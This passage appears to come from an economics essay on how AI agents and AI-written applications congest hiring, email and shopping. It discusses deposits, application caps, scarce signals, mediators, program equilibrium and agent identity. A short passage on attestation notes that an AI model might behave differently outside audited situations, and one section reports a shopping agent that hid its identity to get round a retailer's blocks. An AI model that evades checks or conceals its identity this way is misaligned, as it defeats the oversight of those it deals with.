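Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, proposed a fee that honest senders would usually get back. The recipient sets a deposit that strangers must pay to make contact, and returns or keeps it after reading the message. If the deposit is 50p, a sender whose messages annoy 2% of recipients loses an average of 1p per message, while a spammer whose messages annoy 99% loses nearly 50p. The sender usually has a good idea of what the message is worth to the recipient, so the deposit gives the better-informed person a reason to be selective.

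A deposit can even produce more surplus than a filter that never makes a mistake. Suppose a message is worth £5 to the sender and nothing to the recipient, who spends time worth 50p reading it. The filter blocks it. With a deposit of £1, the sender sends the message and loses the deposit but still gains £4, while the recipient gains 50p. Loder and colleagues also compare deposits with a tax on every message. The tax applies even to messages between friends, whereas recipients can waive the deposit for people they already know. But because recipients keep the deposit, they may set it too high and lose messages that would have benefited both sides.

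In hiring, the temptation to keep deposits could be a serious problem. An employer that advertised a nonexistent job and kept a £3 deposit from each of 1,000 applicants would make £3,000. Loder and colleagues recognise that recipients might misstate what they want in order to collect deposits, but suggest reasons to return the money, such as building a reputation, competing for good senders and showing interest in further contact. These reasons are weaker for an employer dealing with hundreds of people it will never hire. Loder and colleagues also consider sending forfeited deposits to a charity or the government, which would remove the temptation but leave recipients with no compensation for reading unwanted messages.

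Lim (2008) argues in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam* that hijacked computers may also make deposits unworkable for email. A spammer who controls someone's computer might be able to spend that person's money as well as use their processing time.

Deposits and fees may discourage bad messages without making the remaining ones seem more valuable to recipients. Loder and colleagues cite an experiment by Kraut and colleagues (2003) in which senders who had to pay for email stamps sent fewer messages and chose recipients more carefully. However, the recipients did not treat the postage as a sign that a message was valuable.

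### The NIH limit on grant applications

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, caps applications instead of charging a fee. Since the 25 September 2025 deadline, it has accepted at most six applications a year from each principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project. NIH (2025) explains that AI had let investigators submit more than 40 applications in a single round, which could unfairly strain the review process. The limit covers new applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions, but not training or conference grants. NIH also does not consider applications that AI has substantially written, and it bars reviewers from using AI for their critiques.

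The six-application cap affects very few people. According to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025), only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six applications in 2024. If each of them had sent ten, the cap would have removed about five applications for every 100 applicants. It protects reviewers from someone who sends 40, but not from a general increase, because a researcher who used to send one application could send six with AI's help and stay within the limit.

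An application with several principal investigators counts towards each one's limit of six, according to Wake Forest CTSI's *Research Administration Network Update* (2026). Busy researchers therefore have a reason to lead fewer projects together, and they can get around the cap by letting a colleague lead. UC Davis tells its staff that running another institution's part of a project doesn't count unless NIH regards them as a principal investigator on the application.

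There seems to be no published measurement of the cap's effect. Applications for the September 2025 deadline count towards the 2026 limit, so the first full year under the cap ends in December 2026. AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025* reports that success rates fell in fiscal year 2025 from 27% to 20% for established investigators and from 26% to 19% for early-career investigators. But the fiscal year ended days after the cap began. NIH had also started to pay for multi-year grants in one lump sum, which left less money for new ones, and more early-career researchers had applied. These changes will also make it hard to isolate the cap's effect on later success rates.

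### When a cap helps both sides

A stricter cap would affect many more people, and *Managing Congestion in Matching Markets* (Arnosti, Johari and Kanoria, 2021) analyzes who would benefit. In the model, applicants pay a cost for each application and employers pay to screen each applicant. Employers can't see whether an applicant has already taken another job, so they may screen someone who then rejects their offer.

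If applying takes little effort and there are more jobs than applicants, many of the people employers screen have already found work. Employers then waste most of their screening effort, which cancels out the whole benefit of hiring, and some give up. Arnosti and colleagues prove that a suitable cap on applications helps both sides in this case, because employers meet more people who are still available and applicants put less effort into competing with one another.

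If there are more applicants than jobs and screening is cheap enough, the waste falls on applicants. Writing r for the number of applicants per job, applicants together keep at most a share

1 − (r − 1) ln(r / (r − 1))

of what the jobs are worth to them. With 14 applicants for every ten jobs, the share is at most a half, and with 19 it is at most a third. These limits hold however little each application costs, because people respond to cheaper applications by sending more. AI therefore can't solve the problem by making applications easier, just as it couldn't in the Tullock contest. With a well-chosen cap and low costs, applicants can keep nearly everything, though employers may lose a little.

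A fee can have the same effect as a cap for employers, but applicants are better off with the cap. In the earlier example of 100 jobseekers and ten employers, a cap of two applications each would stop the long-shot applications written by AI and raise the average jobseeker's surplus from 33 to 86. A fee of 4 per application would also stop them, but each jobseeker would pay 8 in fees, leaving a surplus of 78.

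In the model by Arnosti and colleagues, a fee leaves applicants better off only if they get the money back or the application makes screening easier. Applicants in the model don't know in advance which jobs would suit them, so a fee can't lead them to choose better. A fee did lead the workers in Huang and colleagues' paper to choose better, which probably explains why the results differ and suggests that the model is too pessimistic about fees in some markets.

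### A limit on applications per job

A platform can also limit how many people apply for each job. Horton and Vasserman, in *Job-Seekers Send Too Many Applications*, tested this on a large online labour market with 46,000 job posts. The platform hid each post in a random half from other workers once it had 50 active applications or five days had passed. Employers who wanted more applicants could reopen the post with a button.

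Only about 7% of employers pressed it. The limit had no detectable effect on whether employers hired anyone, how many people they hired, what they paid, how long the work lasted or how they rated it. Each application to a job with the limit was about 17% more likely to succeed. Only about a tenth of jobs attracted enough applicants to reach the limit of 50, but those jobs received about 40% of all applications, so the limit spared workers a lot of wasted effort.

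This is the best evidence that a market can lose many applications without harm, but AI agents could weaken the result. The limit favours whoever applies first. Applications most often arrived about half an hour after the employer posted the job, so people who checked the site regularly had a reasonable chance. If AI agents applied within seconds, they could fill all 50 places before anyone else saw the post. Applicants would then have the same reason to pay for speed as the restaurants in Magentic Marketplace. A platform could avoid this by collecting applications for a day and choosing 50 at random, but applications with little chance of success would still take places from better ones.

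### Why scarce signals are credible

An applicant's AI can write "you are my first choice" to every employer, so employers learn nothing from the sentence. They can learn more from a token that each applicant can use only once. Suppose the token raises the chance of an interview by 10 percentage points wherever the applicant sends it, and an interview is worth 100 with a favourite employer and 40 with any other. Sending the token to the favourite adds 10 in expected value, and sending it elsewhere adds 4. However well the AI writes, using the token on one employer means giving up the chance to use it on another. Unlike paying a fee, this is no harder for a poor applicant than for a rich one.

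The token shows interest and is only indirectly related to ability, in that applicants have a reason not to waste it on a job they have no chance of getting. The token is most useful to employers who worry that a good candidate will turn them down.

Candidates in the economics job market and applicants for US medical residencies can already send a limited number of such signals. They can also send ordinary applications, so the total need not fall. If residency programmes interviewed only people who had signalled, applicants would have no reason to send other applications. If programmes used signals only to choose between similar candidates, people would still apply widely. *Stable Matching with Interviews* (2025) cites research on how the number of signals affects the outcome, as well as separate proposals to cap applications in medical markets.

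Signals can also reduce the number of matches, as Arnosti and colleagues note in discussing a model by Kushnir (2013). For example, three candidates might all signal to one hospital while a second hospital interviews only candidates who signal to it. The second hospital then fills no places, although one of the three would gladly have accepted a place there.

### Experiments with paid signals

LaMontagne's *Can Costly Signals Fix Hiring?* describes two field experiments on online labour markets that tested signals costing a little money. In the first, workers bid for three places at the top of an employer's list of applicants, and only some employers, chosen at random, could see that these workers had paid. Boosting an application in this way made a hire about 41% more likely. Four-fifths of that increase came from the position at the top of the list, and only a fifth from the label showing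 that the worker had paid, which is the part that works as a signal.

People further down the list may therefore have lost much of what boosted applicants gained. But employers who saw the label were more likely to hire the same worker again, which suggests the label also improved some matches. Workers boosted only 17% to 18% of their applications, so they seem to have chosen carefully which ones to boost.

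The second experiment replaced a signal of workers' availability that was no longer informative. Workers could state their available hours for free, and 88.6% claimed at least 30 a week, however busy they were. The platform then offered workers an "Available Now" badge for about $0.30 a week and showed it to a random half of employers. The experiment ran for ten weeks with 84,425 employers and 243,126 workers. Employers who could see the badge signed about 2.6% more contracts.

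The badge addresses the problem in Arnosti and colleagues' model, where employers waste effort on people who are no longer available. Still, 2.6% may overstate the gain to the whole market, because some of those workers might otherwise have signed with employers who couldn't see the badge. Two years later, workers with the badge received about 50% more invitations than those without, but stronger workers had been more likely to rent it from the start. LaMontagne reports effects on invitations, hires and contracts, but not on how many applications workers sent.

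Greenhouse has introduced a free signal for ordinary jobs. Candidates can mark one application a month as their "dream job", across all the companies that use its software. Fortune (2026) reports that candidates have used the feature nearly half a million times and that, according to Greenhouse's chief executive, employers hire them at about five times the rate of everyone else. The mark itself may account for only part of that difference, because people probably save it for jobs that suit them unusually well, and employers might have hired many of them anyway. Greenhouse could measure the effect by hiding the mark from a random half of employers, as the other platform did with its badge.

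### Acting alone and opening more accounts

These measures differ in who can introduce them and in how easily a sender can get around them with a second account.

| | Who can introduce it | What a second account gives the sender |
|---|---|---|
| Fee per message | An employer, email provider or platform | Nothing, unless new accounts get free credit |
| Refundable deposit | Any receiver with a way to take payments | Nothing |
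| Cap on each person's applications | A platform, or a funder like NIH | Another full allowance |
| Cap on applications per job | An employer or platform | Another chance to get in before the job closes |
| Scarce signal | A platform or association that many employers use | Another set of signals |

One employer can gain by charging a fee even if no other employer does. In the example with 100 jobseekers, an employer that charged 4 while the other nine charged nothing would receive only the 20 promising applications. Its chance of finding someone suitable would rise from 43% to 88%. In practice, good applicants with plenty of choice might avoid that employer, and others might suspect a scam. Loder and colleagues point out that email deposits don't need a law either, but they expect senders to prefer recipients who ask for less. An email user who was the only one to demand a deposit would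 probably miss some welcome messages from strangers.

A single employer can't cap the total number of applications a person sends, because it sees only the ones it receives. NIH can cap applications for its own grants because they all go through NIH. A job platform that limits each person's applications may push people to use other platforms as well. Even if it doesn't, a generous limit may achieve little, since applications on Freelancer.com increased despite its monthly limits.

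An employer acting alone can't create a scarce signal either, because it can't know whether an applicant has sent the same signal to ten others. Greenhouse can enforce the limit across its own customers, but if every hiring-software company offered a similar mark, a candidate could have several "dream jobs" each month. To prevent this, the companies would have to share one count, and a company whose mark already attracts candidates has little reason to share a count with rivals.

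If a platform caps each account at ten applications, an applicant with five accounts could send 50. An AI agent could make those accounts easier to open and manage. False identities are less useful to jobseekers than to spammers, because a jobseeker eventually has to use their own name to be hired. A platform could compare the names and work histories on different accounts and withhold signals from duplicates, though proof of identity would be more reliable. Extra accounts are a greater problem when the sender only wants to get a message read, or to pass the first round of screening before anyone checks who they are.

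## Mediators, binding commitments, agent identity and law

Fees and caps limit how many messages people send, but everyone can still use the most aggressive AI agent available. People might agree to use milder ones if each could be sure that the others would too. A third party or the agents' own code could enforce such an agreement. Both approaches depend on knowing whom each agent represents and on whether a business may turn an agent away, a question courts have begun to decide.

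### Choosing an agent as a game

Anyone who uses an AI agent to negotiate has to choose its model, instructions and tools before the bargaining starts. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz treat this choice as a separate game, because an agent's results depend on which agent the other side chose.

In their example, two parties bargain over a contract. Each can use a strong, expensive model or a weak, cheap one, and the second party can also pay for a tool that looks up market prices. Each cell gives the first party's payoff after costs, then the second's.

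| | First: strong model | First: cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| Second: strong model | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Second: cheap model | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Second: strong model and tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Second: cheap model and tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

The first party does better with the cheap model whatever the second chooses. The second always does best with the cheap model and the tool. Each therefore gets 3.90, although both would have had more with strong models and no tool. The first party would have gained only 0.01.

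Most of the waste comes from the tool. With cheap models, it adds 0.24 to the surplus but costs 0.91, a net loss of 0.67. The second party pays for it anyway, because the tool raises its share of the surplus from 45% to 53%. This leaves the second party 0.05 better off and the first 0.72 worse off.

If the platform banned the tool, the total would rise from 7.80 to 8.47, the highest in the table. But the second party would get 3.85 instead of 3.90, so it would not agree to the ban without compensation. If the first party paid it 0.10, both would be better off than without the ban. Without the payment, the second party has a reason to move to a platform that allows the tool.

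### Bans, payments and recommendations

Madmon and Tennenholtz use "mediator" for anyone who changes the game in this way, including a platform that bans a tool. A mediator can also offer payments, recommend choices or decide what information to release.

Suppose two firms must choose whether their agents negotiate in ordinary language or in a fixed format. If both choose ordinary language, the first firm gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose the fixed format, the first gets 3 and the second gets 5. If they choose differently, each loses 2. A mediator could promise to pay 8 to any firm that chose ordinary language when the other did not. Ordinary language would then be the best choice for each firm whatever the other did, so both would choose it and the mediator would never have to pay. In an earlier version of *Position*, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) got the same result by promising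 6 to the first firm alone. Either promise works only if the firms believe that the mediator could pay.

The mediator could instead toss a coin and recommend the same format to both firms. Each firm would get 4 on average, and neither would gain by ignoring the advice, since each loses 2 if their formats don't match. But a recommendation alone can't end a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by ignoring advice to hold back. A recommendation wouldn't help with the price tool either, since the second party gains from using it whatever the first does.

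A platform may also know things that the developers who build agents for it don't, such as how adventurous its customers' tastes are. It could give each developer a slightly different hint about these tastes, so that the agents suit customers on average without all being alike. The developers would have to trust the platform to follow its stated rule for giving hints, even when another rule would earn the platform more.

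### A test with data from language models

Madmon and Tennenholtz also apply their method to results from GLEE, a benchmark in which language models bargain with each other. Two people, Alice and Bob, each choose one of 13 models, and the models take turns making offers. The payoffs are averages over dozens of market settings. Without a mediator, the only equilibrium is for Alice to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Bob to use Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

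| | Total payoff | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No mediator | 0.073 | – |
| Platform allows only Google's Gemini models, except Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.082 | +11% |
| Platform recommends models and gives vouchers for following the advice | 0.095 | +30% |

In the voucher scheme, the platform picks a pair of models at random, using probabilities it calculated in advance, and recommends one to each person. The vouchers cost the platform 0.0073 on average, about a third of the increase in total surplus. They are a transfer to users, so they don't reduce total surplus, but the platform would need a way to recover the money. An increase in total surplus also doesn't guarantee that Alice and Bob both gain.

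To choose which models to allow, the platform needs accurate results for all 169 combinations of the 13 models, and a 14th model would add 27 more. Without them, it could make a mistake such as allowing all the Gemini models. That would create a second equilibrium in which both people use Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the total would be lower than with no restriction. The models in the data are already old, so a real mediator would need new results with every release.

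A platform that sells its own models also has a reason to recommend them even if they don't raise the total. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that mediation can stifle innovation, hurt people who did well without it and harm outsiders such as toolmakers. They suggest designing mediation so that nobody loses, and counting affected outsiders as players.

### A mediator that acts for its members

A mediator needs much less information if it acts only for people who sign up, an arrangement that Dov Monderer and Tennenholtz studied in earlier work. In the first example of a prisoner's dilemma, two job applicants get 50 each if neither uses AI and 40 each if both do. If only one uses AI, that applicant gets 70 and the other gets 20. Suppose a mediator uses no AI if both sign up, but uses an AI agent for an applicant who signs up alone. The table shows what an applicant gets.

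| | Rival signs up | Rival stays out and uses AI | Rival stays out without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign up | 50 | 40 | 70 |
| Stay out and use AI | 40 | 40 | 70 |
| Stay out without AI | 20 | 20 | 50 |

Signing up with the mediator is never worse for an applicant than staying out, and it is better if the rival signs up too. Each applicant can therefore join without trusting the other. The mediator needs only a record of who has joined, not the exact value of the job to each applicant.

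A mediator does need to stop members from cheating. A member who secretly used AI while the mediator did not would get 70. Recruiters in the experiments by Abbas Nejad and colleagues could not tell which letters involved ChatGPT, so a mediator could hardly enforce a promise to write unaided. It could more easily enforce a limit on messages that all pass through its own platform. Agreements are also harder to maintain in large groups. If one refusal among 200 applicants made the mediator use AI for all the others, a single person could end the agreement.

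### Programs that read each other

In *Program equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz showed that code can do the mediator's work. Each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. The simplest one that sustains cooperation has two lines:

1. If the other program's text is identical to this one, hold back.
2. Otherwise, use AI.

If both applicants submit this program, the texts match, so neither program uses AI and both applicants get 50. If one applicant switches to a program that always uses AI, the texts no longer match, so the other program also uses AI and the applicant who switched gets 40. Switching to a program that never uses AI would be even worse, because the other program would still use AI and the applicant who switched would get 20. Neither applicant can gain by changing programs, so both holding back is an equilibrium even though they play only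 once.

The program is fragile, because an extra space in one copy is enough to make both sides use AI. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2019) describes a program that avoids this problem. In the applicants' case, it could hold back 10% of the time without checking anything. The rest of the time, it would simulate how the other program responds to it and copy that response. Two such programs would simulate each other about ten levels deep on average, until one level held back without checking, and every level above would then do the same. An applicant whose program always used AI would get 43 on average against it, which is less than 50. Programs with different wording can cooperate as long as they respond to cooperation by cooperating.

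Programs like these make restraint possible but don't guarantee it. If one applicant's program always uses AI, the other's best response is to use AI too. Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what that player could secure alone. Two sellers could therefore use the same method to keep prices high at their customers' expense.

### Why language models are harder to trust

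A language model's equivalent of source code is billions of numbers, which its developer usually keeps secret. Even someone with access to them would struggle to predict how the model would negotiate. Its behaviour also depends on its principal's private instructions, and the developer may replace the model the next day. Comparing two models' files would therefore show little about whether their agents will refrain from escalating.

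One alternative is to verify what software an agent is running without publishing it. Some chips can sign a statement identifying the exact software they have loaded, which is called remote attestation. An auditor could test a model with a particular set of instructions, and the other side could then check that it was dealing with the tested version. This would expose a secret update. But the auditor can test only some situations, so the model might still behave differently in others.

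A short program that controls what the model can do is easier to verify than the model itself. A language model might write all the offers, while 20 lines of ordinary code stop it from sending more than five a day or accepting a price below an agreed floor. Both sides could read those lines, and attestation could show that nobody had changed them. A deposit that the principal loses for breaking the agreement is simpler still, if a third party can observe the breach.

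All of these methods apply to a particular agent, not to everything its principal does. An applicant whose registered agent keeps to a limit on applications can still send more through another chatbot.

### What agent identity proves

Web browsers identify themselves with a line of text called a user-agent string, which any software can copy. A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake. Under Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, the company that runs an agent publishes a key on its website, and the agent signs its requests to other sites. The receiving site can then check the signature against the key, much as an email provider does with DKIM.

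Payments also need evidence of the customer's permission. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, uses signed "mandates" that record what a customer has authorised. For example, a customer might allow an agent to spend up to £200 on a coat by Friday. If the agent buys two coats, the shop, the bank and the customer can all check whether the second purchase was within the limit.

| What a business can check | What it learns | What it still doesn't know |
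|---|---|---|
| Signature from the company running the agent | Whose software sent the request | Which person the agent acts for |
| Permission signed by the customer | That someone authorised this kind of purchase | Whether the purchase is good for the customer |
| Proof that each account belongs to a different person | That nobody is using several allowances | Whether the person's claims are true |

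The last kind of proof would make caps and scarce signals harder to evade if all of an applicant's AI agents had to present the same person's credential.

Linking an agent to a person reduces that person's privacy. A shop that recognises the agent can record every product it compares and every price it rejects, and may learn how much the person is willing to pay. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* warns that agents are well suited to "surveillance pricing", in which sellers use personal data to set prices, because people give agents so much data and access.

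Cryptography can reduce the privacy people lose to identity checks. *Personhood credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler and colleagues, describes credentials that let people show they are real and distinct without giving their names. Someone could use one pseudonym on a job site and another at a shop, and the two businesses could not link them. Each business could still enforce its own limits per person. But someone has to issue the credentials, and people without the right documents might not get them. Accountability also requires that people be traceable in some circumstances, such as fraud, so full accountability is incompatible with complete anonymity.

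### Amazon's case against Perplexity

An agent that identifies itself is also easier to block. Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves and restrict them to the public parts of its site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser, Comet, whose optional agent can log in and shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the agent out of its shop. Perplexity chose not to use a user-agent string that would identify the agent, and Amazon's staff spent many hours building tools to detect and block it.

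Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled that order on 4 August.

The appeal depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the customer's machine, where its agent takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity and receives instructions. The court quoted a brief in which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) and others explained that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) concluded that the customer accesses Amazon and the agent is a tool. He added that Amazon's reading of the law might expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for helping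 Perplexity.

The court also found little evidence of harm to Amazon. Amazon argued that the agent might not choose the best price or delivery method, but the court considered a worse shopping experience a more abstract harm than those in earlier cases. It took the same view of how much customers would blame the agent, given that they had chosen to use it.

The ruling is narrow. Smith wrote that it did not create "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other facts or for other wrongs. A court might treat an agent differently if it works through a browser on its developer's own servers, because the developer's computers would then contact the shop directly. The court said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with customers.

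Amazon has since relied on those terms. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September. Later that month Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and told customers that an unauthorised agent breached the conditions they had accepted. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon also filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, and that both moves rest on contract law rather than hacking law.

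Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the assistant cannot see passwords or payment methods. Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalised recommendations. Bypassing them may make shopping worse for some customers, but it also reduces Amazon's influence over what they buy.

These cases concern who may use an agent, while older US law addresses who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions, so a customer whose agent agrees to a bad price may be bound by it.

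### Open access and closed platforms

Businesses disagree about whether to admit outside agents. Goswami's *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (2026) reports that Amazon banned the shopping agent Muse, while Shopify, which runs online shops for other companies, welcomed it. Williams Sonoma, a kitchenware retailer, has banned outside AI shoppers but has its own agent, Olive, according to KQED's *Too Many Bots in the Kitchen?*. In November, Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) found retailers still divided.

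*The Agentic Economy* (2025), by David Rothschild and colleagues, contrasts "agentic walled gardens", where a platform decides which agents may deal with each other, with an open "web of agents". The difference matters most when a customer wants to compare sellers. Suppose a pan costs £80 at one shop and £60 at another. The first shop has no reason to let its agent mention the cheaper pan, but an outside agent could mention it and save the customer £20. Most of the £20 would be a transfer from the first shop, but the threat of losing customers also gives shops a reason to improve.

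In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar argue for "agent advocates" that users control. They expect agents run by the dominant platforms to increase surveillance and make it harder for customers to leave. They recommend public access to computing power and capable models, open technical standards, and rules that stop platforms from shutting out competitors. An agent from outside the platforms may not be loyal to its user either, since its maker might take commission from sellers.

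Senator Mark Warner's AI Agent Act, a bill in the US Senate, would make large platforms such as Amazon admit outside agents and keep their own agents loyal to users, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents to Amazon* (2026). Warner also wants a federal registry of trusted agents that act like fiduciaries, who must by law put their clients' interests first, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*.

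Open access could make congestion worse. If every customer's agent can question every shop, shops bear the burden of answering, as tradespeople did in Strange Loop Canon's simulation. A rule that lets platforms charge all agents the same small fee, or limit how often each customer's agent asks, would reduce this problem without letting a platform favour its own agent. Platforms would also need some freedom to refuse unsafe agents, and regulators would have to check that safety was the real reason.

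Loyalty alone doesn't end escalation. In a prisoner's dilemma, two agents that each care only about their own principal will both choose the aggressive option. A fiduciary duty could even stop an agent from holding back for everyone's benefit, unless its principal had agreed to a binding arrangement.

### Equal access to strong agents

Some people in Project Deal got worse prices because their agents used a weaker model, and they didn't notice. Giving everyone the same strong agent would remove that disadvantage. Whether it would also reduce waste depends on how the agents use their capabilities.

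Equally strong agents would not help two applicants competing for one job, because their chances would stay the same and both would still pay for the agents. A public subsidy would only move that cost to taxpayers.

Bargaining over a contract can turn out differently, because a strong agent may find terms that create more surplus. In Madmon and Tennenholtz's example, giving both parties strong models and no tool raises the surplus from 10 to 14.22. At the assumed prices, the added cost slightly exceeds this gain, so the surplus after costs falls from 8.47 to 8.14. If all the models cost about 7% less, that loss would disappear.

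If the models and the price tool cost nothing, both parties would choose strong models and the second would use the tool. The payoffs would be 6.10 and 8.37, compared with 5.50 and 4.50 if both used the cheap models, also for free, without the tool. Both parties gain, but the gap between them grows because only the second has the tool. Equal access to models would therefore end the waste in this example but not the inequality, unlike in the job contest, where it would end the inequality and leave the waste.
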